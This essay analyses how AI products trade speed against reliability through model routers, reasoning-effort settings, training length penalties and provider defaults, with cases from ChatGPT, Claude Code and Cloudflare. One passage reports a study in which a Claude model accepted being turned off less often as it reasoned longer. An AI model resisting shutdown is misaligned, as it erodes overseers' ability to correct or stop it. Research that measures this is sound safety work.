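GPT-5's launch went badly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had broken and been out of service for much of the day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He said OpenAI was adjusting when the system switched models and would show more clearly which model was answering. Altman did not give details of the fault, but his description suggests that the fast model answered questions meant for the thinking model. By OpenAI's own count, the fast model's responses contained a major factual error more than twice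 as often as the thinking model's. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the fast model was right 46% of the time without web access, compared with 55% for the thinking model. Users could tell that something was wrong with GPT-5, but not whether the model was weak or the router had failed.

A router that maximises user ratings can learn to favour the less accurate path if users mark down slow answers. Suppose the fast path gets 5% of answers wrong and the slow path 3%, close to the figures from the British medical exam, and users notice one error in four and give those answers a bad rating. The fast path then earns bad ratings on 1.25% of its answers and the slow path on 0.75%. That half-point advantage disappears if one user in 200 marks down a right answer because it took too long. Above that rate, the router will move towards the fast path. The severity of a mistake makes no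 difference, because one that puts someone in hospital counts as a single bad rating, the same as a wrong film date, and one that nobody notices does not count at all.

Switching between models has the same weakness. A user who switches from the fast model to the thinking one gives the router a useful correction, but she will do so only if she doubts the first answer. Someone who switches the other way may have had a question that needed no thought, or may have been in a hurry.

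This is an inference from the kinds of signal OpenAI named, and OpenAI has not reported that its router learned to avoid slow answers. Measured correctness would push the router toward slow answers, at least for questions whose answers OpenAI could check, and the company's description does not include the weight of each signal. Some users may also rate slow answers more highly because they take the wait as a sign of care. The new system at first increased the use of thinking models. Altman wrote a few days after the launch that the share of users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the Plus plan. Those figures count everyone who used a thinking model at all, so they cannot show whether the router sent the right questions to it.

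ChatGPT now leaves more of the choice to the person asking. OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users, and in August 2026 it introduced a slider and a "Think" button that let people set how much the model thinks. In the system card, OpenAI also announced a plan to combine the fast and thinking models into one. The system would then only have to choose how long that model should think, and outsiders would have no separate router to test.

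### Difficulty and stakes

In September 2026, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, released a router that tries to account for the consequences of a mistake. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), its classifier scores each request on complexity (how hard the work is), ambiguity (how unclear the request is), stakes (how serious a mistake would be) and context dependence (how much its meaning depends on what came before).

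A router needs to score stakes separately from difficulty, because a wrong answer to an easy question can do serious harm. Suppose a parent has a bottle of children's paracetamol containing 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres and asks how much to pour for a dose of 180 milligrams. The answer is 7.5 millilitres, which almost any model can work out. Say the fast path is right 99.8% of the time and the slow path 99.95%. If a mistake costs $10,000, the slow path is worth 0.0015 × $10,000, or $15, far more than a 48-cent wait. Now take a difficult chess puzzle that the fast path solves 50% of the time and the slow path 90%. If we value the annoyance of a wrong solution at $1, the slow path is worth 40 cents, less than the wait. A router that scored only difficulty would wrongly send the dose question to the fast path and the chess puzzle to the slow one.

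High stakes alone do not justify a slow answer either. If both paths were equally good at the arithmetic, the parent would gain nothing by waiting. A router therefore needs to estimate both how much more accurate the slow path is and how much would be lost if the answer were wrong.

Estimating the loss from text is the harder part. The dosing question mentions a child and a medicine, which is a strong hint. A request to "tidy up this table" doesn't indicate whether the table holds a hospital's drug orders or somebody's record collection. Deployers often know which it is and could tell the router.

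The results so far suggest that routing to save money does reduce reliability. Cloudflare's own benchmark, as InfoQ reports it, put the router's success rate ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) promises customers that they can "dramatically cut AI spend while maintaining performance". A ten-point drop hardly counts as maintaining performance, unless the failures are on tasks where failing costs little. If Opus costs C per task, the router saves two-thirds of C per task but fails on one more task in ten than Opus would. The saving covers those extra failures only if each costs less than about 6.7 times C, which is $2 for a task that costs 30 cents with Opus. This calculation uses averages. A router that scored stakes well would concentrate its failures on the tasks where they matter least, but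 an overall success rate doesn't show whether it does so.

The problem grows when a model works as an agent, taking many steps to finish one job. Microsoft notes that an agent task can involve dozens of calls to a model, many of them routine, and its router makes a fresh choice for each one. Suppose the fast path adds an error to one call in 500, and any error spoils the job. Over 40 calls, about 8% of jobs would fail for that reason. The user may also mention the stakes only once. She might explain in her first message that the agent is working on the live payroll system, and forty steps later the router receives a request to run a script. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how Cloudflare's stakes score would work in a long session like this.

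### The short follow-up

Ordinary conversations have the same difficulty. Lo gives the example of a user who asks for a plan to redesign part of a program, reads it, and replies, "Yes, go ahead." The reply looks simple on its own, but it authorises substantial work. Until version 1.97, LiteLLM's language-model classifier read only the latest message, so it could easily send this one to the cheapest model.

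Lo tested the classifier on conversations already labeled with the right level of model, including 36 whose last message made sense only in context. When the classifier saw only that message, it agreed with the label 14% of the time. Adding one earlier message raised agreement to 47%, and adding two raised it to 78%, after which more history made no difference. The added history caused no measurable delay. On a wider set of short replies, it raised the estimated cost of answering 1,000 requests from $2.87 to about $6.50, because without it the router had been sending real work to the cheapest model.

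These are a router maker's own figures, and Lo is open about their limits. The labels treat a brief approval as just as demanding as the approved task, which favours a classifier that reads the history. No model then did the work, so the test measured whether the router made the expected choice, not whether the user got a better result.

The fix also has limits. By default the classifier reads up to three earlier messages and only the first 200 characters of each. If a message lists six medicines before mentioning kidney failure, the mention could easily fall after the cutoff. The default also leaves out the assistant's messages, because including them would change which models existing customers' routers choose, and therefore what those customers spend. If an agent proposes to delete the old records and the user answers "yes", the classifier does not receive the proposal that makes the reply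 serious.

Another solution is to remember the earlier decision. TrueFoundry's *Auto Routing* describes a system in which a conversation keeps the highest level it has reached. Later messages can move it up to a stronger model but never down to a weaker one. A reply like "Yes, go ahead" then goes to a capable enough model, as long as the router judged the original request correctly. The drawback is that a simple thank-you at the end also goes to the expensive model.

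Fixing the model at the start of a conversation works less well. At a panel summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, one speaker described a programmer who asks an agent to explain some code, then to add a feature, and then to test it live and track down difficult faults. The kind of work and its difficulty change, so the model that suited the first request may be wrong for the last. LiteLLM used to keep each session with the model that handled its first message, partly to reuse stored calculations, but now turns this off by default. Its engineers examined 4,684 cases in which a conversation returned to an earlier model and found the stored calculations nearly always still available.

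### Testing whether a router adds anything

A router can look successful just because the cheap model is good. If that model handles nine requests in ten well, choosing between models at random will also save a lot of money and cause few errors. A fair test compares the router with a random choice that uses each model as often as the router does.

LiteLLM ran such a test, the *Auto Routing Benchmark*, on two of its own routers. It used 300 requests (everyday chat, programming tasks and reasoning questions with known answers) and three of Google's Gemini models at different prices. One router scored each request on features of its text, and the other compared each request with labelled examples. A judge model from another company compared each strategy's answers with those of the most expensive model. In the table, 50% means the judge found the two equally good overall.

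| Strategy | Cost of 300 requests | Score against the most expensive model | Reasoning questions right, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most expensive model | $9.32 | 50.0% | 82 |
| Router using labelled examples | $3.89 | 46.8% | 82 |
| Always the cheapest model | $0.25 | 43.7% | 81 |
| Router using rules | $3.89 | 41.5% | 71 |
| Random choice, same mix as the rules | $3.78 | 39.2% | 68 |

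The rule-based router did not clearly beat random choice. It also did worse than sending every request to the cheapest model, and cost about sixteen times as much. In a separate set of 100 requests, its complexity score ranked a request that needed the better model above one that did not with probability 0.524, where 0.5 is chance. On chat, the probability was 0.420, slightly worse than chance.

The rules went wrong because they sorted requests by type and not by how difficult they were for the model. They sent 97% of chat requests to the cheapest model and 97% of programming requests to the middle one. But the cheapest model was good enough for only half of the chat requests, yet for 90% of the reasoning questions. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025), an independent study, found a similar fault in a router trained on human preferences, which sent every programming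 and mathematics question to the strongest model, even when a simpler one would have been enough.

The middle model was a poor choice. It cost 14 times as much to run as the cheapest one and answered 63 reasoning questions correctly, compared with the cheaper model's 81, even though it produced more thinking than the most expensive model. For many of these requests, moving up a level made the answer more expensive and less reliable. A deployer who assumed that a higher price or more thinking meant a more reliable answer would have set up the router wrongly.

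The router using labelled examples beat the random choice by 7.7 points. It beat the cheapest model alone by only about three points, within the test's margin of error, and got just one more reasoning question right. LiteLLM points out that the test covers one family of models, that the judge contradicted itself on 32% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and that nobody ran the code. The negative finding is easier to believe than most figures in this market because a company selling a router had little reason to publish an unflattering result for one of its own products.

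Other makers' tests are smaller or less detailed. LiteLLM tested its router against Claude Opus 5 on 21 agent tasks. Each solved 16, and the router cost 27% less. Ten percentage points is only about two tasks in a test this small, so the equal scores don't rule out a difference of that size. *Preferences Over Benchmarks* (Kamath and Gillam, 2026) reports that its router got 90% right and Opus 95%.

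Independent benchmarks of routers are less encouraging than most of those run by the routers' makers. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods using more than 400,000 recorded results from 33 models. Many of the methods performed about equally well on the same test, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All of them fell well short of an ideal router that always picks a model with the right answer. The models have different strengths, so choosing well can improve results, but often only a few models could answer a question and the routers failed to pick one of them.

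A deployer who relies on a router's built-in tools may not notice any of this. LiteLLM shows customers how much they saved compared with sending everything to one top model. Cloudflare's "Potential Savings" view uses the same signals as Auto Router to pick out requests that a faster or cheaper model might have handled, according to Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Savings are easy to display because the prices are public. To count the answers that a stronger model would have got right, the deployer would also have to pay for that model and find someone to judge between the two models' answers.

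## Reasoning budgets: how long a model thinks and who sets the limit

A router chooses between models, but a single model can also be fast or slow, depending on how much reasoning it writes before its answer. Each token depends on all the text before it, so if the model first works out what warfarin and ibuprofen each do, and what failing kidneys change, its answer can build on that reasoning. OpenAI says its models may write anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. At 100 tokens a second, the wait could range from a few seconds to several minutes.

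A reasoning budget is a limit or target for the length of this working. Somebody can cap the length, use an effort level to ask for more or less working, or let the model decide. Current products mix these methods.

### Caps, effort levels and adaptive thinking

The provider's servers enforce a cap by counting tokens and stopping the model when it reaches the limit. Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* describes the cap as a hard cutoff that does not change how the model allocates its thinking. If the model hits the cutoff while still thinking, it returns a truncated or empty answer, and the developer still pays for the thinking. OpenAI's cap can have the same result, so the company recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. A tight cap is therefore a poor way to get a quick answer. If the warfarin question needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the hospital has set the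 cap at 500, the patient waits five seconds and gets no answer.

Google's models before Gemini 3 accepted a thinking budget in tokens, which Google Cloud calls a soft upper limit. Newer Gemini models use thinking levels instead, and Anthropic's newest models return an error if a developer sets a token budget for thinking.

Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a lower level the model still thinks about a hard problem, but less than at a higher one. At low effort, Claude also makes fewer calls to outside tools, and in long agent jobs the small Claude Haiku 5.5 becomes more likely to skip searches or checks, or to stop early. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, adds that effort governs how many files the model reads and how many steps it takes before checking back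 with the user. A deployer who lowers the level to save time may lose some checking too.

Within each effort level, the model adjusts its thinking to the request. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, written for slightly earlier models, explains that Claude almost always thinks at high effort, may skip thinking for simple queries at medium, and keeps it to a minimum at low. Customers cannot switch thinking off on the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, but at lower levels Claude can still skip it for problems it treats as simple.

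Developers can also instruct the model to think more or less often. Anthropic offers sample wording for the standing instructions that ends "When in doubt, respond directly." A hospital that adopts this wording chooses speed in doubtful cases for every patient, and patients normally don't see the instructions. Anthropic warns that such instructions may reduce quality on tasks that benefit from reasoning, and tells developers to measure the effect first.

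### Who can set the level

In ChatGPT, the choice depends on what the user pays. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers can choose Instant, Medium or High, and the more expensive plans add Extra High and Pro. Users on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan can ask for longer reasoning with the "Think" option, but it runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and they can't choose a stronger one.

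When GPT-5 launched, writing "think hard about this" could influence the router. Shortly before GPT-6.2 reached ChatGPT, OpenAI said that on Plus and Pro plans such a request no longer changed the thinking level, and that Instant did not switch to a higher level by itself for complex questions. A subscriber who leaves the slider on Instant and asks about six medicines and failing kidneys gets an answer from Instant. She has more control than the router gave her, but she has to notice that the question is hard. In ChatGPT Business, a separate setting controls whether Instant can use additional thinking automatically.

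Claude's users can change the effort level at any point in a conversation, as Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* explains, although a company's administrator can remove levels or set the default for new chats. *Claude Opus 4.8 Effort Settings*, a third-party guide, reports that free users can change the level too. In June 2026, free and paying users of Google's Gemini app could choose between Standard and Extended thinking, while only AI Ultra subscribers got Deep Think, according to Android Authority. The next month, Google reduced the menu to a single "Extended Thinking" option, as Android Authority's *Gemini app's latest UI change makes it easier to set up thinking* (2026) reported.

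| Provider | Developer | Paying subscriber | Free user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to seven effort values, from none to max, depending on the model | Instant, Medium and High; dearer plans add Extra High and Pro | "Think", on a smaller model |
| Anthropic | Five levels on current models | Effort levels, unless an administrator removes them | Effort levels, according to the third-party guide |
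| Google | Two to four levels on Gemini 3 models, from minimal to high | Extended thinking; Deep Think on the top plan | Extended thinking, as of June 2026 |

A patient using a hospital's chatbot has none of these controls unless the hospital passes them on.

The provider also decides what each level means. Anthropic says in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it chooses its levels as points along the curve relating thinking to performance. It also describes changing the default effort of its programming tool and reversing the change after complaints. The same level name can stand for a different amount of thinking on the next model, as it does for Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5 works at high effort unless a developer sets another level, and Opus 5.5 works at medium. A hospital that never set a level would therefore drop from high to medium without choosing to when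 it moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Its answers might still improve, since the newer model may do better at medium than the old one did at high, but the hospital would have to test that.

### When thinking should stop

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In the late 1980s Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy coined "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that returns its best answer so far whenever someone interrupts it, and whose answers improve the longer it runs. Eric Horvitz studied programs that advise on urgent medical decisions, where a better recommendation may come too late to help. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each step of computation as an action, with its own benefit to weigh against the time it takes.

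The basic rule compared two fixed paths. To decide when to stop, apply it to one more second at a time. Let p(t) be the chance that the answer is right after t seconds of thinking. The model should continue while

(p(t + 1) − p(t)) × L > c.

Suppose that thinking can raise accuracy from 94.8% to 97.2%, as in the British medical exam, and that every ten seconds of thinking adds half of the remaining gain. The first second then adds about 0.16 percentage points and, at $1 a minute, costs 1.7 cents. For the film question, where a mistake costs $1, that second is worth 0.16 cents, so the model should answer at once. If a mistake costs $20, the model should stop after about 10 seconds, and for the $10,000 hospital stay, after about 100. A mistake that costs 500 times as much justifies only about ten times as much thinking, because each further second adds less accuracy.

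Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the improvement it is expected to bring in the program's final choice, minus any loss caused by the time it takes. More certainty is therefore valuable only if it could change that choice. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the woman should avoid ibuprofen, and a further check could raise that to 99% or lower it to 60%. If the model can only advise for or against ibuprofen, and both mistakes are equally bad, the check is worthless because the advice would be the same after either result. The check becomes valuable if the model can also send her to a pharmacist when it is only 60% sure.

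Applying the rule also takes time. The program has to estimate how much another second of thinking will help, but it could first evaluate whether that estimate is worth making, and so on indefinitely. For the film question, unlimited thinking is worth 2.4 cents, and one second spent deciding whether to think would cost 1.7 cents.

In practice, a program can end the regress with a rule that takes little computation. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by judging each computation as if the program would act immediately afterwards. This fails when several steps help only in combination. The first nine steps of a ten-step proof may not improve the answer, so a program that looks one step ahead would stop before taking the first.

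A reasoning model learns during training when to stop thinking and answer. After each token, it either continues its working or begins the answer. It makes this choice in the same calculation that produces the next token, so choosing takes almost no extra time, but the quality of the choice depends on the training. A reasoning model is also a poor example of Dean and Boddy's anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point and still give an answer, because a cap can stop the model before it has one. ChatGPT's newer practice of starting an answer while it is still thinking comes closer to their idea.

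### Whether models stop in the right place

Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). In one set of 2,500 questions, models had to count two things, such as an apple and an orange, described alongside one to five irrelevant statements about probability. The correct answer was always two. In some runs the researchers asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In others they let each model choose how much to reason, collected five answers to every question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

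Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. When DeepSeek R1 was given five distracting statements and could choose how long to reason, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions. Anthropic describes much the same fault in a tutorial for current users, in which a model set to too high an effort level reaches a correct answer, keeps checking, and then abandons it.

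A second task asked the models to predict 500 students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades less well. Showing the model eight or sixteen students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

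These tasks were designed to mislead the models, but the same models kept their accuracy on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. OpenAI's o3 even improved with a higher reasoning setting when the distractions were code. All the models in the study are more than a year old. Anthropic says its current Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its gain in capability at high effort, and that gains above that level are uneven. The benefit also varies by task. OpenAI found that reasoning above the low setting did little to help the original GPT-5 find information in long documents, but raised its score on questions about charts by several percentage points.

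Models also reason too long on easy problems. Gema and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Xingyu Chen and others in which reasoning models wrote far more tokens than ordinary models on simple arithmetic, for almost no gain in accuracy. On hard problems, models can stop too soon. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. The models reasoned longer as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which they began to fail completely. They then reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

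Critics replied that some of the largest puzzles needed answers longer than the models could write, and that some had no solution. A model that weighs the value of computation should give up early on a hopeless problem. Giving up is a mistake only if more thinking would have solved the problem, which a token count cannot show. A fairer test would make the model continue to see whether its answers improve.

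Longer reasoning can change a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being unplugged. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned longer, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. They conclude that safety tests should cover the full range of reasoning lengths. OpenAI tests at the lowest settings, which covers most use, but a test at one setting may not predict behaviour at another.

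### A preference for speed that comes from training

Developers train reasoning models by letting them attempt many problems and rewarding right answers. If the reward doesn't depend on time, the models' reasoning tends to get longer. Developers can discourage this by subtracting a penalty for length from the reward.

Suppose training awards 1 point for a right answer and deducts 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Another 1,000 tokens then increase the expected score only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point. At 100 tokens a second they take ten seconds, which is worth about 17 cents under the basic rule. The penalty therefore implies that a mistake costs about $17. That is too much for the film question and far too little for the hospital stay, but the model learns the same tradeoff for both.

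Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published a more elaborate penalty in its report on the *Kimi k1.5* model (2025). The system compares several attempts at the same problem and gives each right answer a length reward of

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A wrong answer gets this figure or zero, whichever is lower. If the attempts range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a right answer of 1,000 tokens gains 0.5 and one of 3,000 gains nothing. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens also gets zero, but one of 5,000 loses 0.5. When a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, the scores differ only by length, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning at first, so it introduced the penalty gradually.

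Training a model to reason more briefly can have little effect on its average accuracy. In *ThinkPrune* (2025), Hou and colleagues trained a small open model under a token limit that they tightened in stages, giving no credit for answers that ran over. Its reasoning on a competition mathematics test shrank by half, and its accuracy fell by about 2%. But the test has only 30 questions, and the average doesn't show whether the loss fell on the hardest ones. In *Just Enough Thinking* (2025), Xiang and colleagues penalised length heavily on problems the model usually solved and lightly on the rest. This also halved average reasoning with little loss of accuracy, and it gave better results on the hardest problems than a uniform penalty did. A uniform penalty therefore seems to reduce accuracy most on the problems where thinking is most useful.

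Adjusting the penalty for difficulty doesn't account for how much harm a wrong answer could do. A model can work out the dose of children's paracetamol almost every time, so this method would heavily penalise long reasoning about it. A developer who wanted to allow longer reasoning on such questions would have to mark them as serious during training.

A runtime effort setting does not show how strictly training penalized long reasoning. A model trained under a strict penalty may think less than one trained under a mild penalty, even when both are set to high effort. The API reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, but a customer cannot tell how many it would have used without the penalty. Only the provider could train both versions and compare them.

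Anthropic's experience with wordy answers shows that a written instruction is easier to examine than a trained habit. The company found Claude Opus 4.7 more verbose than its predecessor, which made it "smarter on hard problems" but used more tokens. It reduced the verbosity through training, product changes and a written instruction limiting the length of answers. When users complained about quality, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time, found that the length limit was associated with a 3% drop on one evaluation, and deleted it. Engineers cannot remove a trained habit that way, and a user has even less chance of finding it.

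### Letting the model choose

One argument for letting the model set the budget is that it has information nobody else has. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Anqi Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to read a model's internal activity and predict whether an answer it had reached partway through its reasoning was correct. Stopping when the classifier predicted with high confidence that the answer was correct used 24% fewer tokens without reducing accuracy. The models' internal activity evidently contained useful signs that they had finished, which the models weren't using but might learn to use with better training.

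The right amount of thinking, like the right model, changes from step to step within a job, so a deployer who sets one level for the whole job will waste time on easy steps or risk mistakes on hard ones. Developers can change the effort level between messages with some current Claude models, but their software still has to identify the hard steps.

Gema and colleagues found evidence against letting models choose how long to reason. They tested models on 200 logic puzzles that involve matching people to houses, jobs and so on from a list of clues. When the models chose how long to reason, accuracy fell as their answers got longer, though the results were mixed with imposed budgets. In the shortest answers, the models tended to work through the clues in order, while in the longest they kept testing new arrangements and doubting what they had already established. The researchers suggest that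 models allocate reasoning worse on their own than under an outside budget.

That conclusion may be too strong. When a model chooses its own length, an answer may be long because the reasoning has already gone wrong, and cutting it off would not fix it. The fruit-counting result for Claude Opus 4 is better evidence that extra reasoning does harm, because accuracy also fell when the researchers set the budget. The puzzles do support a more modest measure, in which the system could stop an unusually long answer and either start again or ask another model.

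Even a model that judged p perfectly would often not know L, the loss from a mistake, and a length penalty will already have trained it to trade some accuracy for shorter reasoning. A hospital can counter this by raising the effort level, but it cannot tell from the companies' settings how much accuracy the model was trained to give up.

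## Defaults and fallbacks: how cost, impatience and full servers favour speed

A hospital can raise the effort level only if somebody there knows that the setting exists. Users who don't know about it get the default. A provider can move millions of requests from the slow path to the fast path in a day by changing that default. OpenAI did this in December 2025 and kept the change. Anthropic did it in March 2026 but reversed it five weeks later, after customers complained.

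### ChatGPT stops choosing the slow path

After GPT-5's launch in August 2025, ChatGPT's router automatically sent some questions from free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, to the thinking model. OpenAI ended this on 11 December. After that, their questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI's stated reason in its release note was "To maximize choice", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs*.

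That reason is hard to accept as it stands. Free users could already select Thinking, so they gained no new option, and impatient users could already cut the thinking short with ChatGPT's "Answer now" button. The change removed only the slow answers that people had not asked for.

Wired, which spotted the release note, reported two facts that suggest other motives. Free users' use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, as Altman announced in August, and this required more computing from OpenAI. The router had also hurt ChatGPT's number of daily active users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to expect faster answers to be better, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise instead of withdrawing the router.

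Suppose, as an invented example, that users ask a million questions a day, the router sends 7% of them to the thinking model, and only 1% would go there if users had to choose it. Ending automatic switching then moves 60,000 questions a day to the fast path. With the 29-second wait and the 2.4-point accuracy gap used earlier for the medical exam, users save about 480 hours of waiting a day and get 1,440 more wrong answers. If a slow answer costs three cents, OpenAI saves $1,800 a day, or $1.25 for each extra mistake. Impatience counts for so much because everyone who asked one of the 60,000 questions can feel the difference in speed, but few of those who got the 1,440 wrong answers will ever find out.

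OpenAI continued in the same direction on 10 January 2026, when it shortened the thinking time in two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking, Standard and Light. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it did so because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". The same update accidentally shortened Extended, the setting for people who want more thought. OpenAI cut Standard slightly again on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. For 25 days, people who had chosen the slower setting got less thinking under the same label. OpenAI says it periodically adjusts default thinking times after experiments to find the best balance between quality and speed, but it published no figures for either.

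In April OpenAI added "Fast answers", which replies more quickly to common factual questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. It is on unless the user turns it off in the settings. This is probably what almost everyone wants when they ask what year a film came out. But Fast answers don't draw on past chats or memory. Someone who told ChatGPT last month that she takes warfarin, and now asks for just the usual dose of ibuprofen, might get a correct general answer that is wrong for her. To avoid this, ChatGPT would have to recognise that her question needs a personal answer before it looked at the chat that mentions warfarin.

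Paying users kept automatic switching for nine months longer than free users and had a setting to turn it on or off. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired it for Plus and Pro subscribers too, except for switches made for safety. By then OpenAI had begun showing advertisements to Free and Go users in several countries. If impatient users visit less often, the company probably now loses advertising income as well.

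### Claude Code's five weeks at medium effort

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which the model reads, writes and runs code for the user. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.6 there in February 2026 and set the default effort to high. Some users then found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and that it used up their allowances quickly. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks, and avoided the occasional very long waits. On 4 March Anthropic made medium the default.

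Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a visible effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting deeper thought, but most users kept the medium default. Anthropic now calls the March change "the wrong tradeoff". It restored high effort as the default on 7 April because users had said they would prefer more intelligence by default and would choose lower effort for simple tasks.

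Anthropic and its critics disagree about how openly it made the change. The company says a dialog in the product explained the new default and the reason for it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, posted on 6 March that users could change the setting at any time and that their choice would persist (Axios, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*). But many users complained that Anthropic had not drawn attention to the change (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

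Both accounts can be true. People dismiss dialogs without reading them, and even a programmer who reads one about a setting can't tell from it that a particular mistake three weeks later came from that setting. Some users also lacked the remedy Cherny described. Nolan reported that in mid-April, Pro subscribers using Anthropic's desktop app or Cowork, its agent for office work, could not change the default.

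The dispute over motive is harder to settle. Anthropic had suffered outages and tightened its usage limits at peak hours, and users suspected that it was short of computing power. Anthropic denied to Axios that this was the reason for the change. It later listed, as one benefit of medium effort, that users' allowances lasted longer. That fits either explanation, because using less computing power per task lets subscribers do more before reaching a limit and also lets the company serve more subscribers with the same machines.

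### Two more savings that lowered quality

The default was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse that spring. In another, on 26 March, Anthropic's engineers began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions left idle for more than an hour, to make them quicker and cheaper to resume. That reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. After an idle hour, the stored calculations for the conversation have expired, and the system has to process all the text again.

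A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn instead of doing it once. Claude kept editing code with less and less record of its reasons, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. Each deletion also made the stored calculations useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. The change was meant to save computing, but it probably used more. The bug had passed several human and automated reviews and many tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

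The last change was the instruction to write less. It set a limit of 25 words between uses of a tool and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic released the instruction on 16 April, after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests then revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, which Anthropic associated with the instruction, so it removed the instruction on 20 April.

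The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or in its staff's own use of the product. Users had even less information. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, found that Claude had gone from reading several files before an edit to editing almost at once. Cherny replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, told his followers that Claude was sloppy even with effort set to max. Medium effort could not explain his trouble, but the idle-session bug might.

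Anthropic has since promised to run broader tests on any change that could reduce intelligence, and to release it gradually after a trial period. That should catch a loss like the 3% drop sooner. It would not by itself have prevented the March change to the default, because Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort was slightly worse and judged the time saved to be worth the loss.

### What the users' reactions show

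ChatGPT's free users and Claude Code's programmers may have objected to different things because they noticed different problems, not because free users want speed and programmers want care. Programmers soon discover many of the mistakes, while someone asking about her medicines mostly notices the wait. A programmer may also be doing something else while the agent works, so a long wait matters less to him.

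If Wired's report is right, the fall in daily users would show that something about the router put people off. To know whether it was the waiting, OpenAI would have had to compare similar users with and without the router over the same weeks, because much else in ChatGPT changed between August and December. Even a well-run comparison would only measure how people respond to answers whose errors they mostly cannot see. OpenAI would not learn from it whether the woman on warfarin would have waited half a minute if she had known that the quick answer did not take her kidneys into account.

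Complaints have nearly the opposite weakness, because they come from people who noticed a problem and cared enough to write about it, while satisfied users of medium effort had no reason to post. The complaints also covered the period of the idle-session bug, so some were probably about that. Axios mentions that people may also have grown used to a tool that once amazed them and begun to notice its flaws. Anthropic's tests confirmed that medium effort was slightly worse, but they could not show how many users would have accepted the loss in quality to save time.

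People tend to keep whatever default they get, so Anthropic's report that most users kept medium effort may not mean that they preferred speed. Suppose 70% of users never change a setting, and the other 30% split equally between medium and high. Whichever of the two is the default, 85% of users end up on it, and the company could truthfully report that most users had kept its choice.

The notices and the selector make the result somewhat more informative than that, because many users must have known they could switch. But users can know this without knowing what switching would have changed in yesterday's work. ChatGPT's figures also suggest that defaults matter a great deal. Once the router could choose for them, at least six more free users in every hundred got slow answers on a given day. They probably would not have asked for these answers, whether or not they benefited.

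A provider could learn more by randomly assigning different defaults to similar users and seeing how many in each group switch. It could then show a sample of them the fast and slow answers to their own questions, with the errors marked and the waiting times included, and ask which they would rather have had. Finding the errors would cost money, and the results would differ between questions about film dates and questions about drug doses, but this would at least measure how users choose between speed and reliability.

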